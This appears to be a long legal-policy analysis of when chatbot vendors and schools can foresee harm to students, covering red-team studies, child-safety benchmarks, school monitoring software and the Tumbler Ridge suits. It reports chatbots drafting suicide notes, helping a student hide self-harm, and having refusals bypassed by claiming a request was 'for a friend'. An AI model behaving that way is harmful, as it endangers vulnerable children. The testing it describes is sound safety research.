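Negligence and product liability claims depend partly on which dangers a careful vendor or school should have expected. A few years ago, a defendant could fairly say that hardly anyone had checked how chatbots answer troubled children. Researchers have since run tens of thousands of test conversations, either posing as children or using software to imitate them.

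### Researchers posing as teenagers

One of the best-known tests is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), a study of ChatGPT by a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Its researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each and entered them in conversations of up to two hours. ChatGPT drafted suicide notes for the depressed girl a little over an hour after the account was registered. When it refused a request, the researchers could get an answer by saying the question was for a friend or a presentation.

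They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times to a near-identical model, a version of GPT-4o, through the developer interface. They read all 1,200 replies and labeled 638 (53%) harmful, meaning the reply could lead to injury or unsafe behavior. Almost half of the harmful replies also suggested a way to continue the conversation.

The researchers chose the prompts to probe for failures, so the 53% doesn't measure how often an ordinary teenager receives a dangerous reply. But the app did worse than the developer interface. In the app, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply, compared with 36 through the developer interface, even though each prompt had 20 chances to produce one there. The nonprofit suspects that hidden instructions in the app make the model more compliant. The researchers could also argue with the app when it refused, as a teenager would, and this may have contributed to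 the difference.

The nonprofit ran another test after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies and GPT-4o gave 52, according to Patient Safety Learning. Chance could explain a gap that small, but the result gives no reason to think GPT-5 was safer. In March 2026 the nonprofit and CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots, using accounts for 13-year-olds. Eight helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

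The most useful retest of a current product is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk". OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters and settings for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, had spent the previous weeks testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it could send the same prompts again and compare the replies.

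Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and it told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. But on prompts that clinicians had marked as calling for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The testers also sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, hinting that they were children and eventually saying that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved those accounts to the teen version.

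OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active on the test accounts, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That could explain why some alerts never reached parents. It explains the drop in hotline referrals less well, because a chatbot can give those without being linked to a parent's account. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter chatbot laws, but it also takes money from OpenAI, so it has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the company's failures.

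### What the benchmarks measure

KORA, the research group whose scores Emma Doe's parents cite, put 32 AI models from nine companies through the same set of test conversations, covering 25 kinds of risk to children. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios. Anthropic's models had a median score of 75%, OpenAI's 55% and Mistral's 13%. Across all models, scores were especially low for handling mental health (28%) and for avoiding emotional attachment (27%).

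Newer models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's scores rose almost 40 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but two later models scored lower. Google's Gemini 3 models did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is consistent with what Emma's parents say about the model behind her conversations. A vendor that switches to a new model during the school year may therefore make its product less safe without intending to.

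KORA also reran every test after telling the model that it was talking to a child of a particular age. All 32 models improved, by 26 points on average, but by only 14 points on psychological and emotional safety. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) found a similar pattern with questions typical of children aged 7 to 11. Hints that the speaker was a child raised the models' scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%.

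Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) began *MinorBench* with a middle-school chatbot that some students had misused. They tested six models on questions unsuitable for children, and how often the models answered them varied substantially with the instructions the models had received.

A vendor usually knows that a student account belongs to a minor, and it can tell the model so at almost no cost. If it doesn't, a family that sues could present telling the model as the safer, feasible design that many courts require plaintiffs to identify.

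Other benchmarks have found problems across the industry. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with prompts for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and reported critical safety deficiencies. *CAREBench* (2026) uses prompts in which the danger to a child is often implicit, and a model passes only if it notices the danger and refuses, calms the situation or redirects the user. Every leading model tested had significant gaps. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 models and found a moderate correlation (−0.48) in which more interactive models tended to be less suitable for the child's age. This suggests that vendors may have to give up some of a chatbot's appeal to make it safer.

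A vendor's expert witness could criticize these scores on several grounds. A computer program often plays the child, and another AI model often judges the replies. Reasonable people disagree about some of the replies, since a frank answer about drugs may be good health education for a 17-year-old but wrong for a nine-year-old. Many benchmarks also test a model through the developer interface, without the filters that a vendor adds to its product. A model's poor score is therefore a reason to test the school product built on it, but not proof that the product is equally unsafe.

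### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

A chatbot's model writes each reply by continuing the text it has been given, which normally includes the vendor's instructions and the conversation so far. The instructions make up much of that text at first, but only a tiny part after several hundred messages. Most of the rest is then the conversation between the student and the chatbot, and the model tends to continue in the same pattern. A very long conversation may also exceed the amount of text the model can take in, so that warning signs from early on drop out. Developers have traditionally done much of their safety training on short exchanges, which leaves the model less prepared for long ones.

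Tests are consistent with this account. Common Sense Media (2025) found that major chatbots often gave appropriate, apparently scripted answers to clear mental health prompts in brief exchanges. In longer conversations, their performance "degraded dramatically", and they missed clues spread over many messages. In Arif and colleagues' simulated conversations with children, the largest drop in reply quality was 0.959 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

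How well safeguards work depends on what the student says back as well as on the length of the conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), by researchers at Vals AI and Stanford University, examined 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots, varying the teenager's responses while keeping the scenario the same. When the teenager disputed the chatbot's answer, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the chatbot had instructions written with teenagers in mind. More than 80% of the chatbots showed this effect. Teenagers often argue with adults, so a vendor would struggle to argue that this use was unexpected.

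Even the longer tests are much shorter than the conversations in the lawsuits, which went on for months. apgard, which builds on KORA's testing tool, plans to release a benchmark by the end of 2026 that tracks warning signs over time. Until such tests exist, vendors have better evidence about how a chatbot responds when a student first shows distress than about how it responds after months of use.

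### Whether school versions are safer

In September 2025 Common Sense Media rated Google's two youth versions of Gemini, one for children under 13 and one for teenagers, high risk. The group's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) says they appear to be adult products with extra safety features. The school edition received the same rating four months later.

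Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12* (2026) explains the school edition's rating. Testers found that the chatbot often missed signs of psychosis, mania and other conditions unless they described the symptoms plainly. In one conversation it recognized delusional thinking, then dropped the concern when the tester said nothing was wrong with her. It also immediately undermined its own warnings, for instance by cautioning a student about self-harm and then helping her conceal it. After responding well to one statement about self-harm, it gave dangerous information in the next exchange.

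The school edition consistently told students it was a computer and refused romantic and sexual role-play, so it lacked the features at the center of Megan Garcia's lawsuit. It ended conversations it classified as unsafe, which limits how far its safeguards can weaken. It was generally accurate on core subjects such as mathematics and basic science.

Products built for schools may be safer than those adapted for them. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, the education apps handled conversations more safely than the companion apps and general assistants. KORA tested 11 apps through their ordinary screens, with software playing a child, and an AI judge gave failing grades to 47% of the 1,144 conversations. No app earned an A. The best predictor of a safe app was whether it avoided flattering the child.

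The comparison is encouraging but rests on little data. KORA tested 11 apps in total, few of them educational, with only four conversations per app for each of its 26 risks. Still, the result makes sense, because there is less reason for a tutoring app to act like a friend.

### A fourth-grade book report

In December 2025, fourth graders at Delevan Drive Elementary School in Los Angeles had to write a book report about Pippi Longstocking and either draw a cover or make one with AI. One girl used Adobe Express for Education, design software that her teacher had provided. She asked for a red-headed girl with long stockings and braids sticking straight out, an accurate description of the character. The software produced sexualized images of women in lingerie and bikinis.

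CalMatters' *AI images scandalized a California elementary school* reports that other parents got similar results on their children's school Chromebooks. The district said the images didn't meet its standards and that it was working with Adobe. An Adobe vice president said the company had made changes within 24 hours of hearing about the problem, but didn't answer questions about how it had vetted the tool. Adobe tells teachers that the product's guardrails "help ensure that content is appropriate for K-12".

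The child did the assignment on a school laptop with the software her teacher gave her, and she didn't try to get around a filter. The fault also appeared on other families' machines, so modest testing with fourth graders' likely requests could have found it before release. The district has a better excuse than Adobe because the AI feature was a recent addition, and a school that had approved the design software earlier might not have known to check it again.

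The incident would be a weak basis for a lawsuit, because upset without a recognized injury rarely leads to damages. It is more useful as evidence in later cases, because it shows that a product sold for classrooms can fail when a young child uses it exactly as instructed.

### How many students confide in AI

Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. More than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety. Common Sense Media's figures for the same year also show that 37% of tweens and teens had used AI to discuss their feelings or personal problems. Herlin reports that 12% of teenagers turn to AI for emotional support. The questions differ, since a child who once complained to a chatbot about a friend would count in the first figure but perhaps not in the second.

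These surveys include AI use on phones and home computers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, asked more directly about schools in a 2025 survey of about 1,000 US high school students. About 42% said they or someone they knew had used AI for companionship. Among students who had talked with AI for personal reasons, nearly a third had done so using a device or software from their school. That figure doesn't separate chatbots the school chose from those students opened on a school laptop, but a district can no longer assume that students have personal conversations with AI only on their own phones.

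### How often students are hurt or helped

The tests show that children can get harmful replies from most of the leading products, often without any trick. They don't show how often students receive such replies or how often the replies lead to injury. KORA cautions that a bad grade signals danger but doesn't prove that an app has hurt a particular child.

No one can calculate the injury rate from lawsuits either, because some families never discover the conversations and others sue over deaths that a chatbot may not have caused. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that was more than a million people a week. But this figure doesn't measure injuries, since many of these people would have been in distress anyway and ChatGPT may have helped some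 of them. A better estimate would require the companies' records of what children write and what happens next. Herlin has asked AI companies to share anonymized data for this purpose.

The evidence that chatbots help distressed students is no stronger. In 2024 Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 adult students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students had chosen the app and were reporting its effect on themselves, and the survey had no comparison group. In *Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support*, Common Sense Media credits companies with improving suicide prevention, but it found failures on other conditions that together affect about 20% of young people. It has also examined five therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) rates one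 of them an unacceptable risk but describes what a safer design looks like.

Researchers know more about how chatbots affect learning, because they can randomly assign students to use one and then give everyone the same exam. In a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, Bastani and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot with a version designed to give hints. The ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had access to a chatbot. The hint-giving version largely prevented this loss.

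*SafeTutors* (2026) treats lost learning, rather than toxic content, as the main risk of AI tutors. *EduZone* (2026) points out that a reply can be wrong for a classroom even if it breaks no general safety rule. But American courts have usually refused to award damages for poor teaching, so students can rarely sue over lost learning, even though it is the harm with the best experimental evidence.

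### What a court could now call foreseeable

A kind of harm can be foreseeable even if nobody knows how common it is, because published tests can show that a defendant should have expected it.

A court could find that, by the end of 2025, the vendor of a general chatbot could have foreseen that students would confide in it, that it might help a distressed child hurt herself or hide her distress, and that its safeguards might weaken as the conversation went on. The studies of ChatGPT and Gemini had reported most of this by November. After the Pippi Longstocking assignment, a court could also find that sexualized images in response to an innocent request were foreseeable, at least for companies that sell image generators to elementary schools. Google has a better argument that it could not have foreseen the particular weakness of Gemini 3 Flash, since Herlin's comparison of models appeared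 in 2026, after Google had released that model. The vendor of a narrow algebra tutor can also argue that most of the evidence concerns general chatbots, though it should still expect some students to type about other subjects.

Schools received the warnings too. In August 2025, Education Week reported on the ChatGPT study in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025). The California School Boards Association's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health* relayed Common Sense Media's "unacceptable" rating of chatbots for mental health support. The January 2026 report on Gemini's school edition warned schools about their own liability. A district that has since given middle schoolers a general chatbot, with no rules about personal conversations, would struggle to argue that it couldn't have expected students to confide in the chatbot and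 get bad advice.

A school has less reason to foresee a fault introduced by an overnight update, or a danger in a product it doesn't think of as a chatbot. Emma's school had blocked Gemini and ChatGPT, the products named in the early warnings. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search Poses Unacceptable Risk to Kids* (2026) found that AI Mode repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis, but it came out in July, four months after her parents found the note. Published tests also can't give a school notice of a danger to a particular student, which a court may require, as Maryland's did in *Eisel*.

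## Who can see the danger, and whether seeing it creates a duty

Published tests show that some students will get dangerous replies from chatbots, but not which students. To identify them, someone has to read what each student types. The vendor's systems process every message, although its staff may never look at one. The school usually sees only what its monitoring software reports, and parents may see nothing. Supporters of vendor liability say the vendor had the warning signs on its own servers. Vendors can reply that storing a message isn't the same as knowing that a child is in danger.

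### From a typed sentence to a phone call

Gaggle, one of the main monitoring companies, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 US school districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how its system works. An algorithm scans what students write or search for on school laptops at any hour, and on their own devices when they log into a school account. When it detects possible signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer at Gaggle. If the reviewer thinks the problem may be serious, the company alerts the school. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones school officials, and in rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

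The school then decides whether to contact parents. A counselor in Vancouver, Washington, told reporters that the district did so immediately in about half of cases.

Not every company has all these steps. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock outside school, but only six mentioned human reviewers. The paper listed Gaggle among the companies without reviewers, which conflicts with the newspapers' account, so the websites may understate the amount of human review.

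The software can read conversations with some chatbots and on some devices, but not others. GoGuardian (2025) announced before the 2025 school year that its Beacon software could detect signs of self-harm in chats on sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Talkie-AI. According to Lightspeed Systems' *Governing AI in Schools*, the company's web filter records full conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, but not yet with Claude or MagicSchool. A separate Lightspeed product can still raise an alert over worrying language in Claude.

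The recording feature needs a browser extension on a Chromebook, Windows or Mac computer, according to Lightspeed Systems' *How K-12 Districts Can Monitor Student AI Use Without Blocking It*, so it wouldn't capture a conversation in an app on a student's phone. Lightspeed's list of recorded chatbots also doesn't include Google's AI Mode. In Emma Doe's case, the alert that reached her parents was about a Google document, not her thousands of messages to AI Mode.

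The largest published count of student conversations comes from Securly, another monitoring company. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) covers nearly 1.2 million interactions with AI in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. Securly flagged 2% of them as possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm, compared with 0.4% of students' internet searches. One student had asked a chatbot to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts, and Securly gave the district the student's name.

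The 2% comes to more than 24,000 interactions, or about 18 in an average district over 12 weeks, few enough for staff to read. Securly's chief executive pointed out that the company has spent years refining its alerts for searches and has only just begun flagging AI conversations, so more of the new alerts may be false. The difference between chats and searches therefore may not mean that students confide more in chatbots.

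### How often the alerts are right

Monitoring companies rarely publish their error rates, but the Associated Press obtained figures for the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. The monitoring company Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents to the district in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In one photography class, Gaggle wrongly flagged students' pictures for nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office.

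Lawrence received about 120 alerts a month, of which roughly 40 deserved attention. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each took a counselor five minutes and the other alerts included children in real danger. District officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Nobody outside the district has tested that claim, and testing it is hard because when a suicide doesn't happen, there is no proof of what prevented it.

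In Vancouver, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrollment, in a single year. The district's three-year contract cost $328,036, which the reporters compared to the cost of one extra counselor.

The Lawrence figures also leave out the students whom the software missed. RAND, a research organization, interviewed school staff and health care providers for *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). K-12 Dive reported that some of them described cases in which the tools had identified an at-risk student. But in an essay for Time, the researchers wrote that no study had examined how many at-risk students the programs failed to flag, or what happened to students after an alert. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the researchers, told the Seattle Times and the Associated Press that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school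 without enough counselors.

O'Daffer and colleagues still found little research on effectiveness in 2025. A court deciding whether a careful school would have used the software has many success stories but almost no measurements of effectiveness.

### When an alert does harm

In August 2023 a Tennessee eighth grader's friends were teasing her about her complexion and calling her Mexican, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle, a monitoring software program, detected the joke in a chat linked to her school email, and police arrested her that morning. According to a lawsuit by her parents, officers strip-searched the 13-year-old, and she spent the night in jail. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so the software wasn't the only cause of her arrest. Gaggle's chief executive,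 Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had used the joke as a "teachable moment".

An alert about suicide can also bring in the police. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations of students, or about one for every seven alerts, according to Lurye. Some of those students may have needed urgent care, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

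Other alerts expose private information that has little to do with danger. In the Vancouver documents, reporters found at least six students whose writing may have revealed to school officials that they were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender. Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023, after an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. In a survey cited by Gizmodo, 6% of educators said immigration authorities had contacted them because of student activity picked up by monitoring software.

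Students who know about the monitoring software may write less freely. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her Chromebook, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, noted that student journalists in Lawrence persuaded the school to exempt their files from monitoring. Student journalists and artists then sued the district in 2025, alleging unconstitutional surveillance.

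The same caution makes the software less useful. The Vancouver counselor said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them, and the school can't see what a student writes on her own phone. Some students deliberately type messages where staff will read them, as did a middle school student in a district near Seattle who may have been a trafficking victim.

### Whether a district is safer not looking

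Krent and colleagues argue that monitoring software expands what a school can be responsible for. A school seldom learns what a student writes at night unless it uses this software, which may send it a warning about a named student at any hour. The school's special relationship with that student may then require it to respond, even if the danger is at home.

Krent and colleagues also think a district that ignores an alert could lose its immunity. Immunity usually protects school staff when they use their judgment, for example about whether a student's behavior is worrying enough to call a parent. They argue that the software replaces that judgment. Once it indicates that a warning is needed, passing the warning on is a ministerial act, like carrying out an instruction.

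This creates what Krent and colleagues call an "anomaly", in which a district that doesn't buy the software learns about fewer dangers and is less likely to be liable. They find this less troubling than it sounds, because a district that follows the software's alerts gains a defense. If the software raised no alarm, the district can say that it used the best available technology and acted reasonably, much as a doctor can point to accepted medical practice.

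The argument about notice fits the case law well. New York's rule from *Mirand* requires specific notice of a danger, and an alert containing a student's name and her own words is about as specific as notice can be. In *Burns v. Gagnon* (2012), Virginia's highest court let a jury decide whether an administrator was liable for staying silent after a warning of an imminent attack. Such a warning should count the same whether it comes from a classmate or from monitoring software like Gaggle.

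Krent and colleagues' argument about immunity is weaker because alerts are so often wrong. Officials in Lawrence had to use judgment to decide which third of the alerts to take seriously. Krent and colleagues also advise districts to record their reasons whenever they disagree with an alert, which assumes that staff are free to disagree. A court could more easily deny immunity for steps that need no judgment, such as opening the alert, sending it to the right person and removing former employees from the contact list.

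The defense they describe has also become less reliable since 2019. A district can't take a lack of alerts as reassurance if it knows that its software doesn't monitor the chatbot its students use.

A district can also take on a duty by offering protection that parents rely on, as in the Colorado case about first graders' bicycles. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), a mother stopped walking her child across a dangerous intersection because the New York police had posted a crossing guard there. One day the guard was ill, the police didn't tell the school, and the child was injured in an accident. New York's highest court allowed the mother's claim because she had relied on the guard.

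Parents might rely on monitoring software in the same way. If a district announces that it watches for signs of suicide in AI chats, a mother may stop checking her child's laptop herself. Krent and colleagues therefore advise districts not to oversell the software. But parents can rely only on protection they know about, and Zoe Reiland's father did not know for years that her district used Gaggle. So a district that doesn't tell parents about its monitoring may face fewer claims based on reliance than one that does. The American Academy of Pediatrics nevertheless recommends telling families how the software works and who sees the information.

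For now, a public district that doesn't buy monitoring software is probably safer from damages claims, because immunity protects policy decisions such as whether to buy it, but that could change. Krent and colleagues compare the software to smoke detectors, which were once an expensive novelty. By 1999, an Ohio appeals court was willing to let a jury treat the absence of smoke detectors as evidence of negligence. Monitoring software is already common. In a survey cited by O'Daffer and colleagues, nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools used it. But its benefits are much less well established than those of smoke detectors, and unlike them, it can read students' private writing.

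### Tarasoff and the companies that run chatbots

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her.

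Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued after a therapy patient killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The duty comes from the therapist's special relationship with the patient, so it applies even if the therapist has never met the victim.

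Lior (2026) reports in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, and 17 permit them to. California has also applied the duty to warn to schools. In *Phyllis P. v. Superior Court* (1986), which Krent and colleagues discuss, a mother sued after her child was molested at school and later raped. An appeals court held that the school should have told her about the molestation.

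Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes a similar but narrow duty for AI companies. It would apply most clearly when a company's automated system has flagged a conversation as dangerous and staff have reviewed it. The company might then have to restrict the account, or alert the authorities or an emergency contact. She thinks the duty would be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists in one respect, because people have less legal right to confidentiality when talking to a chatbot. Courts also wouldn't need to decide whether a chatbot is a product, since the claim would be for negligence.

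Lior acknowledges serious difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence poorly, and a company with millions of users would raise many false alarms. Often there is no identifiable victim to warn. A broad duty could lead companies to watch their users more closely and pass private conversations to the government. It could also encourage them to stop monitoring conversations so they can claim they didn't know about a danger, though Lior expects courts to reject such willful blindness. A statute like Oregon's, which requires companies to detect suicidal conversations, deals with this problem more directly.

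She illustrates the proposal with *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit by the father of a 36-year-old man who took his own life in October 2025 after forming what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with Gemini. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged his account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. If that is true, Google could hardly argue that it had no way to detect the problem, but it could still argue that no employee had read the conversations. A court would then have to decide whether an automated flag counts as knowledge.

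Two precedents make it harder for a suicidal student's family to rely on *Tarasoff*. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn parents about their daughter's risk of suicide, because *Tarasoff* concerned violence against others. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found no special relationship between Character Technologies and the boy who used its app. Lior sees reasons to extend the duty to self-harm, perhaps with a warning to a family member, depending on the user's age.

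Her proposal fits school accounts better than ChatGPT's general users. The district knows who each student is, so the vendor wouldn't have to guess who needs help or whom to tell. The vendor could alert a counselor instead of the police, so a mistaken alert would do less harm. The school receiving the warning also already has a special relationship with the student.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

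On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She allegedly shot her mother and stepbrother at home before killing six people, five of them children, at the local secondary school. OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Edelson PC (2026), which also represents Adam Raine's parents, filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California federal court that April. The complaints allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025 for gun violence and planning, and that a specialist safety team reviewed it, concluded that she posed a credible and specific threat to real people, and urged the company's leaders to notify the Canadian police. The leaders allegedly overruled the team and closed the account without telling anyone outside the company. She then opened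 another account and allegedly continued the same conversations.

Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. They include teachers, students and a principal who were at the school. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province later filed its own suit, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

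OpenAI admits that it didn't alert the police, and Altman has apologized to the town for that. The company said the conversations hadn't met its threshold for a report, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told reporters it was "completely untrue" that the people who made these decisions didn't prioritize safety, according to Claims Journal. He also denied that Chris Lehane, the executive whom the September suits blame for the decision, was involved.

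OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On December 7 it asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes its argument that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The company also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Days before that filing, a judge had refused to keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed, allowing only narrow redactions.

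The 1,800 refusals help OpenAI show that it didn't assist the shooter willingly. They also help the plaintiffs, because they suggest that the software repeatedly detected a problem. But the best evidence of knowledge is the safety team's alleged recommendation, because it came from people who had read and understood the conversations.

OpenAI's strongest argument concerns whether there was an identifiable victim. If the shooter never named the people she meant to kill, OpenAI could not have warned them, although it could still have called the police. This argument would help a vendor much less if a student told its chatbot that she planned to kill herself, because the person in danger would be the user.

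If the court recognizes a duty, a school vendor whose staff had read such a conversation and done nothing would struggle to argue that its case is different. If the court rules for OpenAI, plaintiffs could still argue that a school vendor owes students a duty, since the shooter was an adult threatening others and no school had supplied her account. The court could also send the cases to Canada without deciding what duty California law imposes.

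### What a workable alert would need

A vendor's alert changes the school's legal position as well as the student's chances of getting help. Once it arrives, the school can no longer say that it had no notice, and its counselor, who now knows about a particular student, may have a duty to act. A vendor worried about its own liability could therefore forward every sad message and leave the district to sort them, so the vendor and the district need to agree on a threshold for alerts.

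The threshold for an alert should depend on the response it will trigger. OpenAI's requirement of an immediate risk makes some sense for a call to the police, who may arrive armed at a child's home. It is too strict for a message asking a counselor to talk to a student the next morning. A vendor could telephone the school when a student describes a plan to hurt herself soon, and send a routine message when she has mentioned hopelessness on several days. A trained person should read the conversation before either alert goes out. If such reviewers had removed half of Lawrence's false alarms, the district would have received about 80 alerts a month instead of 120, and half of those would have deserved attention. The reviewers would also have to be skilled enough not to discard real alerts.

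*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools, responds to a worrying message. The chatbot first tells the student that it is concerned and asks whether it has understood her correctly. If she confirms a severe problem, it asks standard questions about how serious the risk is, gives her a hotline number and helps her make a safety plan, while the system emails and texts school staff. If she says no, a clinician reviews the conversation within 24 hours. This is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous message. But Nicole Eisel also denied being suicidal, so a denial shouldn't delay the review of an explicit plan until the next day.

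Each alert needs a named recipient, normally a counselor, and a substitute for nights and holidays. The vendor could send a test message every month and call the district if nobody confirms receiving it, so that an outdated contact is caught before an emergency. Parents usually need to know too, but the counselor should decide how to tell them, because the conversation may reveal that a parent is abusing the child or would throw her out for being gay.

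The response deadline should apply to the school as well as the vendor, because a deadline for the vendor alone wouldn't ensure that an adult reads the message. For example, if the vendor reports an immediate danger and the counselor doesn't acknowledge it within 15 minutes, the vendor could call the counselor's substitute, then a parent the district has approved for emergencies, and the police only if no one answers.

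The counselor needs the passage that caused the alert and enough of the surrounding conversation to understand it, but not months of the student's private thoughts. Access should require a login. Gaggle used to send links that opened without one, and Vancouver's schools accidentally gave reporters links to almost 3,500 sensitive documents. Gaggle has since limited this access to 72 hours, and says it still allows it because emergency contacts need to respond quickly from their phones. A one-tap login on a registered phone would protect the student better and add only a few seconds.

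False alarms shouldn't stay on a student's record. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* says that after 30 days the company deletes material that doesn't indicate a threat, but that it keeps incident data until the student leaves, the district ends its contract or the district asks for deletion. A district could require earlier deletion when a counselor finds nothing wrong, and bar staff from using safety alerts to punish students for swearing or cheating.

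Students and teachers also need to know in advance that the alerts exist. During Durham's trial of Gaggle, a teacher promised a student that an assignment about mental health would be confidential. According to a classmate, nobody in the room, including the teacher, knew the software was running, and the student was "blindsided" when it reported something private to school officials.

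## Whether schools can refuse or control the product

An alert about a student helps less if the school can't act on it. A counselor who learns that a girl confides in a chatbot every night may want the district to turn it off for her. The cases for holding schools responsible and for settling safety by contract both depend on the district being able to do this. Google is the best test of whether districts can, because it supplies most US schools and has changed its settings several times since 2024.

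### How Google opened Gemini to students

Google let teenagers use Gemini on personal accounts from November 2023 but kept it off their school accounts while it consulted educators and built more controls. In June 2024 it offered the chatbot to US students aged 13 and over on school accounts and let administrators decide whether to enable it, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024). In 2025 it extended the app to all users of its school software, according to TechRadar's *Google rolls out Gemini for schools and students*.

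At that stage, students under 18 normally had Gemini on a school account only if their district had chosen it. Google told schools in *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* that such features were "off by default for teen students". It also announced that Gemini would be on by default for the 2025 school year but didn't follow through, according to Common Sense Media.

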